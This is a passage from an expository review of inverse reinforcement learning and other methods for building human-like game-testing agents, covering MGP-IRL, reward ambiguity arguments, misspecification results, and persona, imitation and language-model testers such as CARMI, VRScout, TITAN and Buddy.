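The simplest repair would be to record what the avatar discovers. The interaction state counts the avatar's contact with the ninth wall but doesn't record whether the wall stopped it. If the state also recorded each contact's outcome as "blocked" or "passed", a feature could reward pushing the bucket into a wall that let the avatar through. The agent would then have to find such a wall before it could earn any reward for fetching the bucket.

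A goal that depends on a discovery would then have to be optional, because many levels have no fake wall and Ariyurek and colleagues' agents stop at the first goal they fail. The memory would also grow, because each wall would have three settings (untried, solid or open) instead of two. For 27 walls, that raises the number of possible combinations from 134 million to about 7.6 trillion.

Recording discoveries could even make an agent miss a bug. On the first level of Game C, the fake wall stops the avatar but lets the left half of the key through. An agent that pushes things into a wall only after the avatar has passed through it would never find this bug, though an agent that pushes things into any wall might.

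A fuller model would give each wall a probability of being fake and update that probability after every contact. It could handle a bug that appears only some of the time and give a small reward for trying the key half at a wall that had stopped the avatar. But the program would need the tester's initial beliefs, which the trace doesn't show.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in medicine. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data set omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may make it look as if B is better and the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

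Their method first fits one reward to all the records, then holds that reward fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment to each record that makes the actions look nearly optimal. The method can't recover the missing fact, but in their experiments the adjustments separated records according to the hidden circumstances behind the decisions.

A studio could use such adjustments to find sessions where a tester seems to have discovered something. But the method assumes that the people in the data are experts, so a careless tester would look like one who knows something others don't.

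### A handful of traces from fifteen people

More recordings improve the reward weights only if a tester pursues the same aim repeatedly. Good testers try to avoid this, so a methodical tester may give the program less to learn from than one who forgets what they have already tested.

The studio could ask testers to repeat one kind of check on several levels. It would get better weights for that check but learn less about what testers would think to try on their own.

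The 15 testers may also not represent players in general. Even if they had been a random sample of the public, a habit shared by 5% of players would have had a 46% chance of being absent from the group, and a habit shared by 1% would have had an 86% chance. Missing these habits can make the agents less like human players and worse at finding bugs, since an unusual habit may be the one that triggers a bug.

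Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that the only recordings available before a game's release usually come from its developers and testers. If the game is unlike earlier ones, nobody may know how the public will play it. They also cite research on the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* in which skill was the most important difference between playing patterns, and weaker players were statistical outliers compared with experts. An open beta would bring in more of the weaker players, but their sessions would mix testing with ordinary play.

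### What people want and how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't show which actions reflect what a person wanted and which were mistakes. By their argument, a studio couldn't separate the two even if it had recorded a tester for so long that it could predict every move on every level.

They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. If π is the observed behaviour, a pair (p, R) fits when p(R) = π. The argument then goes as follows:

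1. The behaviour π is all that observation can provide. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows it perfectly, along with the environment.
2. For any reward whatever, some planner produces π. One such planner ignores the reward and always behaves as π does. The behaviour therefore rules out no rewards.
3. We might hope to choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. But any pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs add almost nothing to it.
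4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.
5. Simplicity therefore doesn't pick out the reasonable explanation, and we need assumptions that don't come from observation.

These are the absurd pairs, applied to a tester:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the tester does, 0 for anything else | Every move was exactly what the tester wanted. |
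| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the tester does, 0 for anything else | Every move was the worst one available. |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | The tester wanted nothing. |

All three predict the same moves everywhere, so recording the tester on more levels doesn't help. When we know how a person chooses, by contrast, more environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains.

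Reasonable explanations have a similar problem. We can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, which adds very little to the program. The resulting explanation describes a tester who is good at finding bugs as one who wants to avoid them but is very bad at doing so.

The weakest part of the argument is step 4, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. Their evidence is that biases are full of detail and that people disagree about what is rational. As an example of that detail, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable explanation might be as short as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not favor the reasonable explanation, and its reverse would still be about as simple.

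The same action can fit two exactly opposite rewards, each paired with a sensible way of thinking. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, because of his confidence, that he will. Similarly, a tester who keeps walking into a wall may be checking it or may have misjudged the way round.

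We usually resolve such cases by looking at what the person does in other situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can do this only because we already share many assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about what people want and what mistakes they make. MGP-IRL makes one by fixing the planner in advance, assuming that every tester follows the softmax rule with β set to 5.

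### When the choice rule is wrong

Fixing the planner removes the absurd pairs, but the chosen rule may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors each common rule can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. One standard they use requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the other requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

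| Assumed rule | When the best policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | Only if the assumption is correct and the person uses every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
| Softmax on the best possible Q-values | If the person takes the best actions most often in every state | If only β is wrong |

The softmax rule is fairly robust by the first standard. A tester can be much more erratic than the rule predicts, as long as the best action is still the most common one in each state. A bored tester who mostly holds down one key breaks this condition. MLIRL uses slightly different Q-values, which account for the person's future mistakes, so the result is only a guide to how MGP-IRL behaves.

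According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), misjudging how randomly a person acts only rescales the reward, within the limits the method sets on its size. But if the person is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task, this leaves an error that further demonstrations can't remove.

None of the standard rules is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong model of how actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even when these are nearly right, the resulting policies are not guaranteed to be similar. In 2022, they had expected that the policies would be. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However small the mistake in the discount, they can't guarantee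 a distance below 0.5, which they call very large.

A reward can contain large amounts that cancel only at one discount. Suppose stepping onto a certain square earns 950 points and leaving it one move later loses 1,000. At a discount of 0.95, the later penalty is worth 950 when the avatar steps onto the square, so the two amounts cancel and can't be detected from behaviour. At 0.94, the penalty is worth only 940. The square now gives a net gain of 10 points, which would overwhelm a weight of 1 for striking a wall. With larger amounts, an even smaller difference in the discount has the same effect.

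This worst-case result proves that a very wrong reward can fit the data, but not that a program will choose it. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards may help, and MGP-IRL does this by leaving positions out of its features, which excludes the special square. But they add that the allowed rewards must include the true one, and MGP-IRL can't express the reward of a tester who cares about one particular fake wall.

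Bugs also make the program's model of the game differ from the testers'. The testers knew the intended rules, but the program replays their traces in the game as it runs, bugs included. In Game A, a tester with the key may strike the door, unaware that a bug has replaced it with one that won't open, and then walk into it expecting to win. That last step achieves nothing in the program's model, so the program has to treat it as a mistake or as evidence that the tester wanted to touch the door.

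The misreading does little damage here, since touching doors is a useful test. But it can also happen at any bug the tester doesn't expect, and the team needed traces from buggy games to see how people exploit the bugs.

### Evidence from outside the trace

Recent work has extended the argument about wants and errors to habit and attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people choosing between pairs of options. How often they prefer one depends on the difference in reward, on how much attention they pay to that difference, and on a default leaning that has nothing to do with reward:

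log odds = attention × difference in reward + default

Take the tester who struck the wall eight times and took the key twice. The log odds are ln 4, or 1.39, and all of these explanations fit:

| Attention | Wall's reward minus key's reward | Default leaning towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.39 |

In the last row, the tester would rather have the key but strikes the wall out of habit. If we rule out defaults like this, we can tell which option the tester prefers but not by how much, because a tester who pays less attention to a larger difference would choose with the same odds. More choices of the same kind would make the figure of 1.39 more precise, but they wouldn't show how large the difference is.

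*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible situations would produce exactly the same passive records but call for different actions, any method that relies on those records alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The paper also lists three ways to overcome this limit: reliable statements from the person, interventions, and justified limits on which situations are possible.

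A studio can design a level on which competing explanations of a tester's behavior predict different moves. For example, swapping the wall and the key will show whether the tester strikes the wall only because it is on the left, where the avatar is facing. The studio can also build known weaknesses into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers short-sighted planning together with preferences, and another approach that starts from the softmax rule and adjusts the planner to fit a person's regular mistakes. For these methods, someone must still decide which departures from good play are plausible.

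Asking testers takes the least effort. People's accounts of themselves aren't perfectly reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. But "which wall were you checking, and why?" is much easier to answer than a question about values, and testers write bug reports anyway. A report that the avatar walked through the ninth wall and the tester then tried the bucket there contains the belief that MGP-IRL couldn't infer from the moves.

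## Other ways to build human-like test agents

Designers can write a test agent's goals themselves or describe them in words to a language model, instead of learning them from recordings of testers. An agent can also copy people's actions without having any stated goal. These approaches avoid some of the weaknesses of MGP-IRL, but each has drawbacks of its own.

### One reward for each group of players

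The method closest to MGP-IRL also infers rewards from play, but it doesn't look for changes of goal within a trace. *Learning User Profiles for Automatic Test of Games* (Fernandes, 2021) sorts traces into groups by playing style and then fits rewards to each group. The game is a small adventure in which the player walks to a flower, collecting coins and fighting or avoiding enemies on the way. The 270 traces cover three levels that share a map but have different numbers of coins and enemies.

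Four numbers described each trace: the distance to the flower, the life remaining, the coins collected and the enemies defeated. A clustering program used them to sort the traces into five groups. Fernandes suspected that the groups partly reflected differences between the levels, because a player who kills every enemy gets 1 kill on the first level and 32 on the third. After rescaling the coin and enemy counts to correct for this, Fernandes chose 11 groups.

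The program then applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to each group. To save computing time, it divided the map's 1,285 squares into eight areas and processed each area separately. Every square has its own reward, so the method can represent a group's preference for coins only as a preference for the squares where its players found them.

This worked poorly once the coins and enemies moved. On a new level with the same map, one of the five agents finished, one died and three got stuck. With 11 groups, three agents got stuck, and the published results suggest that three more died and five finished. Some failures came from the recordings. In one of the original five groups, no player had reached the area with the flower, so the agent had no reward to lead it there. An agent that copies a beginner's early death may help a studio judge difficulty, but it can't test the rest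 of the level.

Grouping has the advantage of using more data for each set of rewards than MGP-IRL, which fits each goal to part of a single trace. With five groups, each set draws on 54 traces on average. However, the rewards learned through grouping are useless on a map with a different layout.

The agent's combat mode suggests a way to avoid this problem. When an enemy comes near, the agent switches to a separate model with only 12 states, based on the distance to the enemy and the life remaining. Neither depends on the map. Fernandes proposes describing navigation similarly, by the distances to coins and the flower, which would make the rewards more like MGP-IRL's kinds of contact.

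### Goals written by designers

Designers who already know which types of player they care about can write the rewards directly. Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, did this for MiniDungeons 2, a turn-based game on a grid of 10 squares by 20. A procedural persona is an agent whose scoring formula represents one type of player. The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, and after each simulation of ten random moves it scores the result:

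| Persona | Score |
|---|---|
| Runner | Closeness to the exit − 0.01 × steps taken |
| Monster Killer | 0.7 × share of monsters killed + 0.3 × closeness to the exit |
| Treasure Collector | 0.7 × share of treasures opened + 0.3 × closeness to the exit |
| Completionist | 0.7 × share of objects consumed + 0.3 × closeness to the exit |

Every persona loses 5 points if the hero dies. Suppose two plans leave the hero equally close to the exit, but in one the hero opens half the treasures and in the other the hero kills half the monsters. The Treasure Collector scores the first plan 0.35 points higher, and the Monster Killer scores the second higher by the same amount.

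The four types come from the team's design experience, so this method needs no recordings. Holmgård and colleagues note that a studio could also derive such formulas from play data, including through inverse reinforcement learning. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find a better rule for choosing which branches to search. In *Playtesting*, Ariyurek, Surer and Betin-Can (2021) report that the evolved rules improved every persona's results.

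A procedural persona keeps the same goal for the whole game. Ariyurek and colleagues' *developing personas* instead follow a sequence of goals, as in MGP-IRL, but the designer writes the sequence. Each goal has its own rewards and a condition for moving on to the next. In their example, one persona kills all the monsters, then collects all the treasure and leaves, while another collects the treasure first. Each kill or treasure earns 1 point while the matching goal is active, and dying subtracts 1 point.

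The conditions can be more varied than the ones MGP-IRL learns. A casual monster killer might stop fighting when its health falls below 20%, and a more dedicated one might stop after killing half the monsters. MGP-IRL could learn the second rule but not the first, because its criteria depend only on how many objects of each kind a tester has tried.

Ariyurek and colleagues also suggest letting two goals overlap, so that the next one starts to give reward when the current one is half complete. With goals like MGP-IRL's, this would remove the penalty for touching the key too early, but it would also weaken the order that makes an agent try the locked door first.

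The team tested developing personas in GVG-AI and in VizDoom, a research framework based on the shooter *Doom*. They concluded that these personas gave designers a better idea than fixed personas did of how different people would play. A later system, RIDGE, blends four personas in one agent and changes the mix according to the situation. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that RIDGE's agent reached both the crafting and the combat parts of a survival game, but succeeded less often in each than the agent specialized for that part.

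Goals written by designers are easy to read and change, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought of. If nobody on the team imagines a player striking the door, no persona has a reason to do it. The synthetic agent in the MGP-IRL study partly avoided this by inserting extra contacts automatically.

### Looking for a different path

An agent trained to pursue even a well-chosen goal tends to take the same path every time. Suppose a level has two exits, 10 and 14 moves away, and leaving by either earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.95 per move, the nearer exit is worth 0.60 and the farther one 0.49. An agent trained to leave the level will choose the nearer exit however many times the designer repeats the training, so the farther exit goes untested.

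A human tester would remember the first exit and try the other. The Alternative Path Finder, from the same 2021 paper, gives an agent something like this memory:

1. The designer trains the path finder on earlier paths through the level.
2. While a new agent learns to play, the path finder compares each state it visits with the states on those paths.
3. The agent loses reward for visiting similar states and gains reward for visiting different ones, on top of the reward for its goal.

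In the example, the second exit becomes the better choice once the total penalty for repeating the old path exceeds 0.11 points. The comparison relies on other researchers' methods for rewarding exploration. Those methods help an agent find the best path, whereas the path finder makes it look for another path to the same goal. Ariyurek and colleagues found that their agents produced such paths.

MGP-IRL's interaction state also discourages repetition, but only until the agent completes the current goal, whereas the path finder discourages it across sessions. In principle, the earlier paths could come from human testers, so that the agent tests what they haven't tried. MGP-IRL uses recordings for the opposite purpose, to learn what testers do so that its agent can do more of it.

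### Play styles set by numbers

Personas come in a fixed set, but a studio may also want play styles that fall between them. An earlier agent called CARI took the reward weights as an input, so a developer could change its style without retraining it. However, nobody knew which weights would reproduce a given player, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve.

*Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) rejects inverse reinforcement learning because it needs a lot of data and usually assumes that all the recordings come from the same kind of player. The paper adds that storing complete traces is a burden during development, while many studios already log totals such as the number of shots fired.

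Their agent, CARMI, uses only such totals. The program first expresses each one relative to other people on the same level:

z = (player's total − average on that level) / standard deviation on that level

If the totals follow a normal distribution, a z of −1.96 for shooting means shooting less often than 97.5% of players do. During training, the agent receives random targets for z and earns reward as its totals move closer to them. At the end of the game, it is penalized for any remaining distance.

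The relative scale is meant to let styles transfer between levels. "Shoot less than most people" still makes sense on a level with more enemies, where "shoot twice" means little. The agent doesn't know the players' average on a new level, so it has to work out from the board how much shooting counts as a little.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues tested this in a turn-based shooter with data from 25 people. CARMI trained on seven levels, for which the team had 175 sets of totals, and then played two new ones. The team sorted the players into three groups by style and compared how often each group won with how often the agent won when imitating it:

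| Group | Players, training levels | Players, new levels | CARMI, training levels | CARMI, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 52% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% | 67% | 52% |
| All | 88% | 95% | 68% | 74% |

CARMI won less often than people did, but its win rate changed in the same direction as theirs for all three groups. A designer who relied on the agent would have predicted that the new levels were easier for the first two groups and harder for the third. The evidence for the third group is weak because the confidence interval for its players' win rate on the new levels runs from 50% to 100%.

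CARMI's mix of totals carried over less well to new levels. On the training levels, its divergence from the players was 6.69, compared with 10.17 for an agent trained only to win (lower is better). On the new levels, the divergences were 9.74 and 9.53, so CARMI was no closer to the players overall than the agent trained only to win.

Totals also don't show the order or purpose of actions. CARMI could match the number of times a tester struck walls without trying the locked door before getting the key. The team claims only that CARMI's play styles are human-like by the chosen measures, not that its behaviour is human-like.

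Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, went a step further and used no human data at all. Their agent plays a game for two teams of two, and six numbers between 0 and 1 describe its style. Three of these are the shares of its score that come from coins, diamonds and kills. The others are its total score, its distance from its teammate and the share of the map it visits. At each step, the agent earns

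r = λ(‖b_old − b*‖ − ‖b_new − b*‖) / ‖b*‖

where b_old and b_new are its style before and after the step, b* is the target, and the bars measure length. The team set λ to 10. Suppose that only two of the numbers counted and the target was to visit 60% of the map and reach 80% of the highest score. This target has a length of 1. An agent that goes from nothing to half of each halves its distance from the target and earns 5 points, with 5 more for going the rest of the way.

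Dividing by the target's length makes every style worth 10 points in total. Otherwise, a target a tenth as long would be worth a tenth as much, and the agent would concentrate on learning extreme styles.

The agent trained on random targets for about 200 million steps, or 5,500 hours of play. Over 1,250 test games, it matched scoring-related targets most closely. It had the most trouble keeping a set distance from its teammate, who was pursuing a different target, and it tended to cover more of the map than requested. It produced moderate styles as well as extreme ones, whereas CARI's styles clustered at the extremes.

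Cilan and Özgövde argue that a learned reward is hard to control because a new style often requires retraining from scratch. This applies to a reward that assigns a value to every square of a map, but less so to MGP-IRL, whose goals a developer can read and edit. For example, a developer can change a goal from striking 33% of the walls to striking 100%. A Sarsa agent then has to learn the level again, but tree search can use the new goal immediately.

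UBCL's controls depend on the six measures the designers picked. Two testers who visit the same share of the map and score the same way look identical, even if one checks every wall and the other waits by the door. A developer could calculate the six measures from a single session of a real person's play and have the agent play in that style. Cilan and Özgövde did not study how well this reproduces individual players, leaving that to future work.

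### Copying actions directly

Some games are hard to describe with a short list of contacts or totals. In virtual reality games, players move their head and both hands continuously, and each movement can matter. *VRScout* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network for these games to copy a person's actions from what appears on the screen.

The network predicts a sequence of future movements at once, then blends overlapping predictions to smooth out mistakes. When the player's hands move fast, it uses fewer old predictions to react sooner. On one song in the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, this adjustment raised the agent's longest run of successful hits from 11 to 73. A simpler network that predicted only the next action soon drifted into situations missing from the recordings and stopped playing coherently.

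The team recorded the same person playing three commercial games for 3.5 hours each. With one hour of data from a game, the agent couldn't perform the right actions. With two hours, it could hit the correct blocks and shoot. With all 3.5 hours, it earned an A on an expert-level *Beat Saber* song and a C in the shooter *Pistol Whip*. The player had more than 200 hours of experience in *Beat Saber* and much less in *Pistol Whip*, which may partly explain the difference.

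At 30 samples a second, 3.5 hours comes to 378,000 samples for each game, compared with roughly 26,000 moves from all 15 testers in the MGP-IRL study. Each sample is less informative than a move, since a hand barely shifts in a thirtieth of a second, but this is still far more data than any MGP-IRL tester supplied.

Wu and colleagues present VRScout as a step towards automated testing, but they measured how well it played, not how many bugs it found. Rhythm games suit this approach because the blocks flying towards the player largely determine what to do next. In the key-and-door game, by contrast, most of the board stays still and the tester decides what to try.

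An agent that copies human play has no explicit goals, so a developer can't tell whether it has finished its test or ask it to strike twice as many walls. If it walks past a door, the developer can't tell whether it missed a test or wasn't attempting one. The team acknowledges that open-world games require more planning and exploration, and suggests combining imitation with reinforcement learning.

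A test agent can also copy people only where their movements matter most. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes Inspector, a 2022 tester that works from screenshots. One part explores the game, another spots important objects, and a third, which learned from human demonstrations, investigates those objects in a human-like way. Because the exploring part chooses where to go, the demonstrations don't have to cover every route.

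### Goals given in words

A developer can also tell a language model what to test. NetEase's agent TITAN starts with a description of a task. It simplifies the game state, for example by describing health as high, medium or low, and recommends about five suitable actions. The language model chooses one. After 20 actions without progress, TITAN prompts the model to review what it has tried and suggest another approach or report a possible bug.

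TITAN, from *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, gets much of its knowledge of testing from people, but as rules instead of recordings of play. Experienced testers helped decide which parts of the game state matter and which actions make sense in each situation. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, TITAN completed 95% of its task attempts, a slightly lower share than the professional testers.

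Buddy, the agent that Riot Games tried on an unpublished role-playing game, needs even less instruction. Maniar and Banatt gave it only the goal "win the game". With GPT-5.6 Luna, it finished the main quest in all three attempts at a median cost of $0.69 a run, but its character couldn't die and won every fight instantly. In a separate run with normal combat, Buddy used the stronger GPT-6 Astra and finished the quest in 39 minutes. It barely escaped from a group of bandits, then bought armour, recruited two allies and went back.

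A developer can change Buddy's style by describing a personality in a text file. An agent told to win through heroic conquest fought the Goblin King, while one told to avoid unnecessary conflict ended the game through diplomacy. Maniar and Banatt expect these different routes to reveal parts of a game that offer too little to one type of player, but they do not claim that such agents faithfully emulate human behaviour.

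They also planted 48 bugs in the game's quests, ranging from missing objects to misleading directions. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of them, or 65%. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted. A judging model with access to the game's code confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and reached no firm conclusion on the other.

Buddy can turn a successful run into a script that repeats the quest without a language model. One script completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes. It checks the game state as it runs, so it can still work after some changes that would break a recording of key presses. Early versions failed when they relied on the recorded positions of characters who had since moved.

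Words can express goals that MGP-IRL's features can't, such as pushing the bucket into whichever wall the avatar has passed through or waiting three turns before entering a door.

However, an instruction to "play like a careful tester" doesn't specify how many walls to strike or when to move on, so the model has to fill in these details. MIMIC-Py, another tool in the 2026 survey, lets developers give a language-model tester different personalities in games such as *Minecraft*. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* warns that a personality prompt is not a validated model of any group of players.

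TITAN and Buddy also play under easier conditions than people do, because both read the game's internal state and use commands such as "talk to this character". Agents that work through the screen have more trouble. The survey cites a test on 20 games in which such agents had Pass@10 scores of 0.68 to 0.76, while humans scored 0.92. Pass@10 normally counts success in at least one of ten attempts. The agents failed mostly on real-time timing and small interface elements, so they may never trigger a bug that depends on a quick reaction.

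Some tests don't need an agent that behaves like a person. In a July 2026 study of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*, for example, the goal was to find exploits, which are unintended ways to gain an advantage. Copying ordinary players could make an agent less likely to find one.

### What recordings still add

Personas, target numbers and written instructions all start from someone's idea of what a player might do, while recordings can contain tests that nobody on the team thought of. In the MGP-IRL study, however, agents using goals learned from traces found only a few more bugs than agents using goals generated from the design. A language model trained on material about many games might also suggest some of the same tests without any recordings.

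Recordings are harder to replace when a studio wants to know how much people do and when they stop. A designer can guess that a careful tester strikes a third of the walls, but only data from testers can show whether the guess is right. Checking any claim that an agent plays like a person also requires human data. Totals from real players made it possible to show that the CARMI agent fell short on new levels. Neither UBCL nor Buddy has been compared with real players in this way.

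None of the language-model testers described here gets its goals from recordings of human testers. The closest systems in the 2026 survey serve other purposes. PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate for the shooter *PUBG*, uses a language-model agent trained on records from nearly 39,000 sessions with real players. It keeps players company and doesn't look for bugs. PlayWorld is closer to testing. Its agent adapts human-annotated reference actions to pursue similar objectives in AI-generated game worlds, and a separate model judges the results.

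MGP-IRL's goals would be easy to pass to a language model, because they consist of named objects, actions and percentages. "Strike about a third of the walls and try the door without the key, then strike the key" is a complete instruction for an agent like Buddy. The language model could handle the navigation and puzzles that limited the original agents, while the tester's trace would determine what to try and how often.

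A language model could also help earlier in the process, by reading a trace and the tester's bug report and suggesting where the tester's goals changed. It might infer that a tester pushed the bucket into the ninth wall because the avatar had just walked through that wall. But it might also give a sensible reason for an accidental move, so a studio would need to check some of its explanations with the testers.
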